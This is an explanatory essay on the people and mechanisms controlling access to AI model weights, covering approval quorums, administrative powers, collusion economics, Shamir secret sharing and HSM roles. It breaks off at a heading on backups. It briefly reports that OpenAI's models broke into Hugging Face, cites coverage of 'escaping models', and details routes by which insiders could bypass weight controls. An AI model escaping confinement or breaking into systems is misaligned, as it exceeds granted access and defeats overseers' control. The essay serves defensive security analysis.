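# Who administers the access-control system at an AI developer

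## What can the administrator of an access-control system do?

An access-control system is the set of accounts, rules, software and keys that decide who may do what on an organisation's computers. At an AI developer, it controls access to many things, including the model weights, which are a model's trained numerical parameters, stored as very large files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model outside the developer's control. Most employees only use the system. An administrator is any person or program that can change it, whatever their job title.

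Suppose an AI developer requires two people to approve any copy of its model weights. AI companies have rules like this. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most capable models, and the company later adopted a version of it for its own weights. In the example, eight employees are on a list of approvers. An engineer who wants to move the weights to a new cluster of machines files a request, two of the eight approve it (the engineer may be one of them), and the storage opens for a few hours. Whether this rule prevents one person from taking the weights alone depends on who can change the list of approvers, the number of approvals required, or the software that counts them.

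### The parts of the system

Access-control software must authenticate a person before it can apply any rule to them. This means checking that they are who they claim to be, typically by a password plus a physical security key. Large organisations do this through a central service called the identity provider, which creates accounts, verifies who is logging in and confirms their identity to other systems. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) named Microsoft's Entra ID as the identity foundation of the company's research environment at that time. The security terms attached to OpenAI's customer agreement require a second proof of identity to log in to the identity provider, which is sensible because that login gives access to many other systems.

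Authorisation is the decision about what an authenticated person may do. A draft of *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, treats authentication and authorisation as discrete functions, both performed before a session with a protected resource begins. So an engineer can be authenticated and still have no right to access the model weights. At OpenAI in 2024, a service called AccessManager managed authorisation. It sent each request to approvers "as defined by policies", required more than one approval for storage holding model weights, and set the resulting permissions to expire after a fixed period. The person who defines those policies need not be one of the approvers.

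The enforcement point is the software that opens or refuses the connection; in the example, it sits in front of the storage servers. NIST's *Glossary* distinguishes it from the "policy decision point", the component that computes whether to allow access. The glossary also defines a "policy administrator", but this confusingly named component is software that sends the commands to open and close connections, and the glossary has no entry for the person who can rewrite the policy.

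The audit log records who asked, who approved and what the software then did. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its security logging after its own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was also reducing standing access in its research environments, which is permission that someone holds all the time rather than for one task.

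Root privilege is unrestricted control over a machine or service, including its permissions and logs. A person with root privilege on the server that runs the enforcement point can bypass it by stopping or replacing the program. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, its rules for outside contractors, allow the use of "root" and "administrator" accounts only when technically necessary and under an approved change procedure.

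### Seven powers above the rule

Advice on protecting weights tends to list controls and leave out the people who run them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, for instance, recommends role-based restrictions on access to the weights, encryption, and storage on secure servers. This is good advice, but somebody has to assign the roles, manage the encryption keys and run the servers. Seven powers of this kind can override the two-approver rule. A developer might spread them over seven teams or leave most of them with one.

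1. Power over accounts belongs to whoever runs the identity provider. They create accounts, reset credentials and restore lost logins. The approval software counts accounts, though the rule speaks of people, so a person who gains control of two approvers' accounts can supply both approvals.

2. Power over the approver list and the policy is the most direct of the seven. Its holder can add a compliant colleague to the list, lower the required number from two to one, or exempt a particular storage location. The software then enforces the new rule just as reliably as it enforced the old one. Emergency access, a prepared route around the normal approvals for use when they fail, belongs here too, since a policy has to name who may invoke it.

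3. Power over the enforcing code and its build process matters because the rule exists only as a program. Engineers write it, and a build service turns their source code into the version that runs. Anyone who can alter either can put into service a version that skips the approvals. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that changes to its deployed infrastructure code needed multi-party approval and that it restricted who could create or trigger the build pipelines. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes additional reviews and designated owners for critical parts of its security code. Such measures stop a lone programmer, provided that the programmer cannot also change the review settings.

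4. Power over the keys can make the approval step irrelevant. If the stored weights are encrypted, a person who holds the decryption key and can reach any copy, an old backup for example, needs no one's consent to read it. Another kind of key signs the permissions that the enforcement point accepts, and its holder can issue a permission that nobody approved. Developers can split a key so that several holders must act together, but someone sets up the split.

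5. Power over the logs does not release the weights to anyone. It lets its holder erase or alter the record of a copy, switch off recording, or silence the alerts. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, describe a dedicated team that continuously supervises who has access to which part of the model infrastructure and how each person uses it. A team like that depends on records which somebody else may be able to edit.

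6. Power over the machines and the data centre covers root privilege on the servers as well as physical access to them. The people who have it may not work for the developer at all. OpenAI's research environment in 2024 ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so some of this power lay with a supplier's staff.

7. Power over the employment of everyone concerned works through people. A manager who can hire, promote, reassign or dismiss the approvers can lean on them or replace them. There is a technical link as well: OpenAI requires its suppliers to revoke a person's credentials within one business day of a transfer or termination, and under a rule like that a personnel decision removes an approver from the system without anybody editing the approver list.

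The last of these is slower than the others and harder to hide, and it usually needs some cooperation from the people under pressure. But it can be used on the people who hold any of the other powers. Of these powers, control over the enforcing code is probably the one research companies unintentionally spread most widely, because researchers constantly adapt their tools. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters story, cites three people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes that confine new models during testing, and that these changes were not always tested for security problems. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The accounts are anonymous, and a sandbox is not an approval system, since it restricts models rather than employees.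 But it is also enforcing code, and by these accounts employees could change such code for their own work.

Running the access-control system is ordinary engineering work, done by a team with a manager. OpenAI's job notice *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes the team that builds the company's identity and access systems, which protect model weights, customer data and critical systems. The manager will scale Access Manager, replace broad standing privilege with narrower access, and make emergency access exceptional. The notice does not state whether one member of that team could change the approval policy for the weights without a colleague's agreement.

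### The smallest sufficient group

The two-approver rule specifies how many people the official procedure requires. A more useful number is the fewest people who together can bring about a protected action by any route, including by changing the rules. Finding it means listing every route to the action, counting the people each route needs, and taking the minimum.

Suppose the ordinary request in the example needs two people. One administrator can edit the policy without anyone else's consent, and one administrator of the identity provider can reset the logins of any two approvers. A change to the enforcing code needs its author and one reviewer. The smallest sufficient group then has min(2, 1, 1, 2) = 1 member.

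The administrator can use the policy route even if she is not an approver and has no permission to copy anything. She changes the required number of approvals from two to one and adds her own name to the list of approvers. She then files a request and approves it herself. Every component works as designed, and the enforcement point releases the weights on a valid decision. If she could edit only the names and not the number, she would still need a second approval, and she could act alone only if she also controlled another account that she could add to the list. This is some protection, but it is weak because many systems contain accounts that belong to programs rather than people.

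Raising the official requirement from two approvals to five makes no difference, since min(5, 1, 1, 2) is still 1. Requiring a second person for policy changes helps with the policy route, but one person can still use the account route. The minimum rises only when the developer closes each route that a single person can take or requires a second person for it, and somebody can still edit the rule that requires the second person.

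Shah and colleagues set the related goal of limiting how many people can "unilaterally access model weights", meaning the number of people who each form a sufficient group alone. This number is worth knowing in addition to the size of the smallest sufficient group. A developer with three such people is better placed than one with three hundred, even though the smallest sufficient group is one person in both cases. Three hundred is a plausible starting point, since the same paper observes that collecting data and training a large model takes many teams, which leaves many people with access to the weights.

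Neither number accounts for detection. An administrator who can copy the weights without help, but whose colleagues would get an alert within minutes, is in a different position from one who also controls the alerts. One can therefore ask separately how many people are needed to carry out the action and how many are needed to do so unnoticed. Doing so unnoticed takes more people if nobody who holds another of the powers also controls the logs.

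### When the suspect is senior

Two-party control works well against the threats for which companies usually adopt it. Anthropic's stated reason in 2025 was that it makes the compromise of any one user account less likely to expose the weights. An outsider who has stolen one engineer's login still needs a second person's approval, as does a junior employee acting alone.

Even where an access rule exists, it may not be independent of a senior insider who comes under suspicion. The approvers may report to that person, as may the administrators who maintain the list and the analysts who would read the log. Someone who has been at the company since it was small may also personally hold several of the seven powers, left over from when three people ran everything.

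Anthropic's definitions show how hard it is to fit administrators into a security standard. Its 2025 account of the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects the weights of models above a certain level of danger, divides insiders by access. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic committed to robust controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated insiders out of scope, while promising further work for higher security levels. According to the change notes for its safety policy, Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025; the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the test is access rather than skill or rank, so the category includes a researcher who can request access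 to the weights and nearly anyone who administers the systems that store them.

Public cases offer little evidence about administrators either way. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, but no court has decided the charge yet. As reported, neither case depended on power over an access-control system. The argument for worrying about senior people is based on how these systems are structured, not on a record of such people abusing them.

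### Theft, and misuse without theft

The example protects against copying, which most security work on weights aims to prevent. Anthropic explains that a thief could run the model on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. Shah and colleagues add that fine-tuning, a further round of training, is often enough to remove the safeguards inside the model itself. The files are large, which helps the defender somewhat. Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, to make it very difficult to steal a whole model before someone notices.

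None of this applies to a person who leaves the weights where they are. An insider with the right permissions could run the model on the company's machines with the monitoring off, or retrain a version of it for purposes the company never approved. Because no copy leaves those machines, the two-approver rule may never apply, and the limit on outgoing data doesn't hinder the insider. The insider can also keep using the developer's computing power, while a thief would have to find it elsewhere.

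Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that staff who evaluate models already often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. It warns of a hypothetical case in which a malicious insider strips a model's safety filters and directs it to carry out a large cyberattack. The argument about AI-enabled coups starts from the same scenario, with the company's leaders as the insiders. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer that nothing in such laws requires those practices to meet a minimum standard.

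A developer therefore needs to count separately how many people it takes to copy the weights, run them without monitoring, retrain them, and change the monitoring. These numbers can differ a lot. For example, copying the weights might take three people at a company where the head of training infrastructure can start a retraining run alone.

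## Does the regress of guarding the guards ever end?

If two administrators must agree before either can change the two-approver rule, somebody can still edit the requirement that they agree. A third rule might cover that person, and so on upwards. Somebody must be able to change each rule so that the organisation can correct mistakes and replace approvers who resign, but anyone with that power seems to need a rule to limit it.

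The chain of guards cannot go on forever, because a company has a finite number of employees. It may end with a person or group whom no further rule restrains, or with a rule that nobody can change. It may loop back to someone lower down, so that people guard each other in a circle. It may also leave the company and end with a court, a regulator or a locked room in another firm's building. These outcomes differ in how many people it takes to misuse the power at the end of the chain, and in whether anybody would notice.

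### Rules for changing rules

Large organisations rarely grant permissions to people one at a time. They attach permissions to roles, such as "storage engineer" or "approver", and assign people to those roles. Someone then has to decide who gets which role. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) uses roles to govern that decision too, and limits which roles each administrative role can assign. Its basic rule, can_assign(x, y, Z), means that a member of the administrative role x may add a user to any role in the set Z if the user already meets condition y, which is usually membership of some other role.

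In their example, an engineering department runs two projects. The security officer for project 1 can make any member of the department an engineer, a production engineer or a quality engineer on that project, but cannot appoint the project lead or bring in anyone from outside the department. The department's security officer can appoint the leads. Only the senior security officer can admit an employee to the department, and even this officer must admit a person before giving them the department's top role. Similar statements control which permissions a role carries and which roles rank above others.

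For the model weights, this might mean that the storage team's administrator can add only vetted staff to the list of approvers, while a different office decides who is vetted. As long as nobody holds both powers, an administrator who wanted to add an invented account to the list would need an accomplice in the other office.

Sandhu and colleagues noticed the regress, since somebody must also administer the administrative roles. They considered adding a second level of administrative roles to manage the first, "and so on", but decided this was unnecessary. In their model, a chief security officer controls the administrative roles and "can do arbitrary modifications". This was reasonable because their problem was scale. An organisation may have thousands of roles and tens of thousands of users, too many for a small central team to manage. But the model divides only the work below the chief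 security officer, who is therefore the only member of the smallest sufficient group in an organisation that adopts ARBAC97 as written.

Separation of duties, an old rule from accounting, means giving the steps of a sensitive task to different people so that none can complete it alone. In a payments office, for instance, a clerk who prepares a voucher may not issue the cheque for it, but may issue cheques for other people's vouchers. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, built a model of computer security on this principle. In their model, employees can change important data only through certified programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Only a person who may certify a program may edit its part of the list, and that person may not run the program.

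The administrator in the earlier example, who put her own name on the list of approvers and then approved her own request, would break this rule, but she could still add a friend to the list without breaking it. The model assumes that the person who certifies a program and the person who uses it do not conspire, and that someone appoints them both and keeps the two jobs separate.

### Can a program check who could gain access?

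With enough rules about rules, it gets hard to see what they allow in combination. An administrator may be unable to give herself access to the weights directly, but able to create an account, put it into a role, and use that role to change another role. It would be useful to have a program that reads the whole configuration and reports whether a given right could ever reach someone who shouldn't have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can do this for every possible system.

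Their model is a table with a row for each subject, typically a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Only a fixed set of commands can change the table. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give anyone the right to read it. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that did not previously contain it. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

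The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer. Harrison and colleagues took an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. They represented each position on the tape by a subject and put the subjects in order by making each the owner of the next. A symbol on the tape became a right that the subject holds over itself. They wrote a command for each move of the machine, and the command creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. This table leaks a certain right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever reach its final state, so none can tell whether an arbitrary table is safe.

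Safety can be decided for some restricted systems. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide it, essentially because no command can then create a subject and also give it rights. (Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects a faulty assumption in the original treatment of this case.) This has little practical value, since realistic systems need such commands. If nobody can create subjects or objects, the table is finite and a program could in principle try everything, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the system. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, lists the problem as undecidable even for "monotonic" systems, where rights can't be removed. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes a specific system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder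 in the same year, for which the checking time grows only in proportion to the system's size.

The safety problem is also undecidable in general for the role-based model that ARBAC97 builds on. An AI developer that wants to know who could gain access to the weights should therefore keep its rules for changing rules few and simple enough to check. Harrison and colleagues similarly concluded that people who verify operating systems have to work on restricted or individual cases.

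A further limit matters more for administrators. An owner can always give away rights to a file, so nearly every system would fail a naive test. Harrison and colleagues therefore advised deleting the trusted subjects from the table before running the test. They also left the "superuser", the account with root privilege, out of their model of Unix. This makes sense for an owner who wants to know whether a file could spread beyond the people they trust, but a good result then depends on the assumption that the administrators behave. A developer that doubts this could put the administrators back into the table one at a time and repeat the test for each. In a system simple enough to test, this would identify every administrator who can open a route to the weights without the help of another trusted person.

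### What would keep a guard honest?

Rules of this kind help only if people apply them honestly, and economists have approached the regress through this problem. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguished the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which also includes the illegal moves people can make. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. Under the two-approver rule, an engineer asks and two approvers decide, but the true game also includes an administrator's ability to edit the list.

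One of Hurwicz's answers to the regress is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. An AI developer could copy this by having the identity team review changes to the approval policy, the policy team review changes to the enforcing code, and the code's owners review changes to the identity provider. Hurwicz wrote that the circle works if watching "implies being successful in creating truthful behavior". This assumes most of what one would like to prove. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objected that guards in a circle have some indirect control over their own guards, which makes it easy for them to collude.

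Collusion is a problem in ordinary hierarchies too. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) argues that coalitions can greatly reduce supervisors' effort and the information they pass on. In its model, an owner employs a supervisor to watch a worker, and the supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the owner cannot see. The worker may pay the supervisor to suppress it, so the owner has to pay at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to hide it. The model assumes that supervisors can hide evidence but cannot invent it, and that both parties to a secret bargain will keep it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds bribes that the worker pays in advance to stop the supervisor from looking. It finds that the owner can ignore this second kind of bribe if supervision is likely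 to produce information cheaply, which is an argument for good audit logs.

Strulovici asked whether a longer chain of guards would solve the problem. In his model, each new monitor investigates the previous monitor's accusation, and any two neighbours in the chain can agree on a bribe. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing must earn at least as much by reporting it as the culprit would lose, because otherwise both gain if the culprit pays the monitor to stay silent. But a reward that large tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating. To prevent this, the punishment for a false accusation must be larger than the reward, since the next monitor won't catch every one. The next monitor's reward must then match that larger punishment, so rewards and punishments grow at each level.

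The required reward rises by at least a constant factor at each level. If an investigation catches half of all false accusations and costs a tenth of the largest reward available, the factor is 1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1.05. After a few dozen levels, the required reward exceeds the largest one available. On these assumptions, honest monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit.

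The assumptions are severe. The monitors care only about money, and neighbours can always make a deal. In the main model, nobody investigates a monitor who reports nothing. When Strulovici allowed such investigations, he got a similar result only if they were weak, meaning that the chances of detecting a false accusation and a false silence add up to less than one. He concluded that institutions need some people who behave ethically. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors". Their ethics rule out corruption, and they have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thought they were rare but did exist. Most companies already rely on them.

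Even an honest reviewer can become careless when nobody misbehaves, because someone who has approved four hundred legitimate changes in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when the monitor's observations are private and take effort. Without telling the monitor, the organiser occasionally instructs the worker to break the rule, then pays the monitor according to whether the monitor's report matches the instruction.

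Suppose that one change in a hundred is a planted violation and that reading a change takes ten minutes. The reward for catching a planted violation must then be worth more than a thousand minutes of the reviewer's time. False alarms must also carry a penalty, or the reviewer could flag everything. Because the worker sometimes breaks the rule on instruction, the organiser gets nearly perfect compliance. Economists call this approach virtual enforcement.

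The scheme depends on the worker keeping the instruction secret from the monitor. Strulovici pointed out that it is also vulnerable to corruption between the organiser and the worker. At an AI developer, whoever plans the test requests for the weights could pass off a real theft as a test.

### Ways to stop the chain

A quorum at the top ends the chain with a group instead of a person. Suppose any three of seven named people can change any rule, including the one that defines the quorum and its membership. No higher level is needed, because the group's own procedure governs changes to that procedure, much as many constitutions set out how to amend them. The arrangement assumes that no three of the seven will conspire and that nobody else can bypass the quorum by issuing new credentials in a member's name or replacing the software that counts the votes. Strulovici noted that several monitors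 at each level may make collusion harder, though they then have to agree on what they found.

Another option is to permanently remove the top-level power to change the rule, so that nobody needs guarding. But then nobody can correct the rule either, and a person who can replace the whole machine may still be able to get around it.

A developer could instead let administrators change the rules but make every change wait, say for seven days, while everyone concerned is notified and any of them can halt it. This needs only one honest person who is paying attention, whereas a 3-of-7 quorum needs at least five honest members. If ten employees receive the notice and each has an independent one-in-two chance of spotting a bad change and objecting, the change gets through about once in a thousand times. But whoever controls the notices or the clock can defeat this safeguard, and people stop reading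 notices if they get forty a day. An urgent repair can't wait a week, so the developer will want an emergency route, which needs a guard of its own. The person who objects may also need protection from the boss.

Physical custody moves part of the problem outside the software. Hurwicz described parking-lot devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving by an unauthorised exit, which work without an honest guard. He thought such devices were perhaps the least important means of enforcement. With computers, they still depend on people, because somebody installs the device, has a key to the room and can order its removal. Still, if an administrator has to enter a particular room to use a power, a thief with a stolen account cannot use it from another country, and colleagues may well see who goes in.

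Law and elections let outsiders check the guardians. In one of Hurwicz's examples, voters remove supervisors who tolerate corrupt officials, so the voters are the top-level guardians, but the officials at the bottom also guard the voters. In another, members of an agency took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who gave a share to theirs. Unelected senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests and advanced their own careers. Nobody had to be virtuous, as long as someone with independent power stood to gain from exposing the bribery.

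It isn't obvious who would play that role at an AI developer. Employees do not elect their administrators, and a court acts after the event, which may be too late once someone has copied the weights. The prospect of prison probably deters most employees, but it does much less to deter a foreign intelligence service using one of them.

### The weakest route in numbers

The value of a quorum depends on the easiest way around it. Suppose each person involved has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The figure is illustrative, and a lower one would sharpen the contrasts below.

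A 3-of-7 quorum fails if at least three of its members are corrupt. If each member independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95⁷ − 7(0.05)(0.95⁶) − 21(0.05²)(0.95⁵), or about 0.4%. If two administrators outside the quorum can each reissue the members' credentials alone, either of them could impersonate three members. At the same 5% chance each, the probability that at least one administrator is corrupt is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Including the quorum's own risk, the total is about 10.1%, some 27 times the risk without the administrators.

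Requiring five of the seven quorum members instead of three would cut the quorum's own risk to about 0.0006%, but would lower the total risk only from 10.1% to 9.75%. Fixing how credentials are reissued would help far more. If reissuing required any two of four separate administrators to act together, the risk from that route would be 1.4% and the total about 1.8%. Adding a chief security officer like the one in ARBAC97, who can change anything alone, would raise the total to 6.7%.

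These figures probably understate the advantage of a quorum, because they reflect only whether enough people are corrupt. Those people must also find each other, which an administrator who can act alone doesn't need to do. A corrupt member who approaches a colleague at random will pick an honest one 95 times in 100, and that colleague may report the approach.

The assumption of independence works in the other direction. People in the same company may share a manager, a grievance, or a laptop model with a security flaw. A simple way to allow for this is to assume a 1% chance that a common cause corrupts everyone at once. Otherwise, each person is independently corrupt with a probability of about 4%, which keeps each person's overall risk at 5%.

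| Arrangement | Risk if people are independent | Risk with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 quorum only | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Quorum, plus two administrators who can each act alone | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| Quorum, plus any two of four administrators | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Quorum and two of four, plus one officer who can change anything | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The risk of the plain quorum triples, and requiring more members cannot bring it below 1%. The arrangements that one person can defeat look slightly safer than before, because several people now tend to be corrupt at once, and where one corrupt person is enough, the others add no risk. Dividing the power doesn't reduce the risk at all in the extreme case where either everyone is corrupt or nobody is, since all four arrangements then have a risk of 5%.

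Once a developer has closed the routes that one person can take alone, it will often gain more from choosing people with different managers, employers and home countries than from adding more members of the same team. Inside a company, a shared manager is perhaps the most likely reason for several people to fail together, and the manager need not corrupt any of them. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a monitor who may face retaliation from the person under investigation. If the organisation intervenes only when the monitor reports something, intervening reveals that the monitor has spoken. Seven honest people who all work under one executive may therefore be a weak quorum, since the executive only has to frighten three of them.

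## How do secret sharing and hardware modules divide control of a key?

If each of the seven people in a quorum had a complete copy of the key, any one of them could use it alone, so each member's part has to be useless without the others. Secret sharing achieves this by splitting the key into pieces. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. It keeps the key whole and splits the right to operate the device. Both methods work well against a thief who has stolen one member's part, but less well against the people who set up the split, back up the key or supply the software.

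### Shamir's secret sharing

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses a puzzle to introduce a method that needs only one number per person. In the puzzle, eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 of them, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three employees, Asha, Ben and Chloe, should be able to recover it. A dealer, the person or program that creates the shares, picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 11 + 5x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Asha receives the height of the line at x = 1, which is 16. Ben receives the height at x = 2, which is 21, or 4 modulo 17. Chloe receives the height at x = 3, which is 26, or 9 modulo 17. Nobody receives the height at x = 0, which is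 the secret.

Two points determine a line, so Asha and Chloe can find it by combining their shares. The height changes by 9 − 16 = −7 over two steps. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 5. The height one step back from Asha's point is 16 − 5 = 11.

Asha learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. A secret of 0 with a slope of 16 would produce her share, and so would a secret of 1 with a slope of 15. For every possible secret s, exactly one slope, 16 − s, produces it. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Cutting a password in half is much less secure, because someone who holds one half can guess the rest far more easily.

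For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola. In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret. Real secrets need a much larger prime than 17, but the argument is the same.

A quorum can create new shares as well as recover the secret. Once Asha and Chloe know the line, they can compute its height at x = 4, which is 14, and give that number to a friend. The friend then has a share that works as well as theirs, and Ben may never find out.

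Removing a member is harder. Shamir pointed out that a departing executive's share is gone only once he has made it inaccessible even to himself. The dealer can issue new shares from another line through the same secret, such as y = 11 + 9x, which gives 3, 12 and 4. Asha's old share and Chloe's new one then produce 5 instead of 11. New shares therefore stop a thief who steals one share before the change and another after it. But two former employees who kept their old shares can still recover 11, so a developer that no longer trusts its former staff has to replace the key itself.

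Some people can also hold more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, signing a company's cheques takes three shares. Each executive has one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. Anyone assessing a quorum therefore needs to know how many shares each person has, as well as the threshold.

### The dealer and the machine that recombines

The dealer knows the secret before anyone else has a share, and can keep a copy. A dishonest dealer can also hand out inconsistent shares. If Chloe received 8 instead of 9, Asha and Ben would recover 11, Asha and Chloe 3, and Ben and Chloe 13. Verifiable secret sharing adds information that lets the holders check that their shares lie on one line. They can then detect the faulty share, but they still cannot tell whether the dealer kept a copy of the secret.

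The machine that recombines the shares is the other place where the whole secret exists. In Shamir's cheque example, a signing device accepts three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs, and destroys the copy. Shamir pointed out that the device need not be protected against inspection, since it contains no secret between uses. It does need protection against alteration, because someone who changed its program beforehand could make it save the key the next time three honest executives used it.

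Distributed key generation needs no dealer. Asha, Ben and Chloe each draw a random line and send each colleague the line's height at that colleague's position. Each person then adds the heights they received to the height of their own line at their own position.

| Line drawn by | Line | Value for Asha | Value for Ben | Value for Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 4 + 2x | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 9 + 7x | 16 | 6 | 13 |
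| Chloe | 15 + 13x | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Sum, modulo 17 | 11 + 5x | 16 | 4 | 9 |

The totals are the same shares as before, but nobody has seen the number 11. Asha knows that her line contributed 4 to it, but she can learn nothing about the number from that without the other two contributions. Practical versions also check for participants who send inconsistent numbers.

Threshold signatures also remove the need for a machine that recombines the key. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone can check with a matching public key. In a toy example, the message is 3 and the signature is the key times the message, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The key is 11, so the signature is 11 × 3 = 33, which leaves 16. Asha and Chloe, whose shares are 16 and 9, could recover the key as 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which leaves 11. The multipliers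 10 and 8 depend only on Asha's and Chloe's positions on the line. To sign without recovering the key, Asha computes 10 × 16 × 3, which leaves 4, and Chloe computes 8 × 9 × 3, which leaves 12. Adding 4 and 12 gives 16, the correct signature. The toy example is insecure because anyone could divide the signature by 3 to find the key. Real schemes do comparable arithmetic in settings where nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication.

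An AI developer could divide control of the key that signs access permissions, so that no administrator can ever issue a permission alone. Dividing control of the key that decrypts the model weights helps less. Several holders could decrypt the weights jointly, but the machines that run the model normally need them in readable form, and a person with root privilege on those machines could copy them without using the key.

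The holders also depend on their software. If one team updates the signing program on Asha's, Ben's and Chloe's machines, that team can collect their shares.

### Who controls a hardware security module?

With an HSM, a dealer still splits the secret and a machine still recombines it, but both are inside a sealed device. According to the administration guide for the Luna Network HSM 7 (Thales, 2025), the device generates a login secret for each role and can split it among up to 16 small USB keys. The holders plug these into a hand-held reader, and the HSM recombines the secret internally. The split secret is only a login, and the key that protects the weights or signs the permissions stays inside the HSM throughout.

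The HSM sits inside a larger machine, the appliance, which has its own operating system and accounts. The HSM's storage contains partitions, each with its own keys and officers. Thales' *User Access Control* describes the following division.

| Role | Ordinary work | Power over others |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance administrator | Runs the network, files and accounts of the surrounding machine | Connects client computers to the HSM; resets passwords of other appliance accounts |
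| HSM security officer | Initialises the HSM, sets its policies, updates its firmware | Can delete a partition, but cannot use the keys in it |
| Partition security officer | Initialises a partition and sets its policies | Can reset the crypto officer's credential if HSM policy permits |
| Crypto officer | Creates, uses and backs up keys | Can reset the crypto user's credential |
| Crypto user | Uses existing keys | None |
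| Auditor | Manages the HSM's audit logs | Can observe the other roles |

FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, requires only one role, a crypto officer who manages the module. User and maintenance roles are optional. The standard's crypto officer does much of what Thales assigns to its security officers, so the title "crypto officer" can mean different powers in different documents. A developer can't tell from a certificate under the standard how many people share control of its key.

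The separation in the table is useful because the people who configure the HSM ordinarily can't use its keys. However, if the policy allows resets, which it doesn't by default, a partition security officer can create a new crypto officer credential that lets its holder use every key in the partition.

Owners can also merge the roles. Thales lets them use one blue USB key for both kinds of security officer, and one black key for both the crypto officer and the crypto user, though it warns that sharing a secret between roles is less secure. The quorum is optional too. If owners enter 1 at setup for both the number of keys required and the total number, one person controls the role.

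With a 3-of-7 rule, the HSM checks that three different keys from the set are present, not that three people are. An employee who has collected three keys can log in alone if the keys have no PINs or the employee knows the PINs. Holders can also duplicate their keys. The HSM won't accept a key and its duplicate in the same login, but a duplicate lets an eighth person contribute to the quorum. The key reader can identify an unlabelled key's role, but not its owner or whether it is part of a quorum. Who can contribute to a quorum therefore depends on someone's records and on the safes where people keep their keys.

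Daily use leaves a bigger gap in this control. Applications may need a key thousands of times an hour, and three people can't be present each time. Thales therefore allows "activation", which lets applications keep using the partition's keys with an ordinary password after the quorum has logged in, until the HSM loses power or someone deactivates the role. Another setting preserves activation through a power cut of up to two hours. While activation lasts, the administrator of a connected application server who knows the password may be able to have the HSM decrypt or sign whatever they choose. They can't copy the key out of the HSM, but being able to use it is enough for many purposes.

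Thales keeps the auditor's role separate so that nobody else, including the security officer, can clear the logs. The logs show that an application used a key, but a developer needs other records to find out which employee caused it and why.

### Backups, resets and updates

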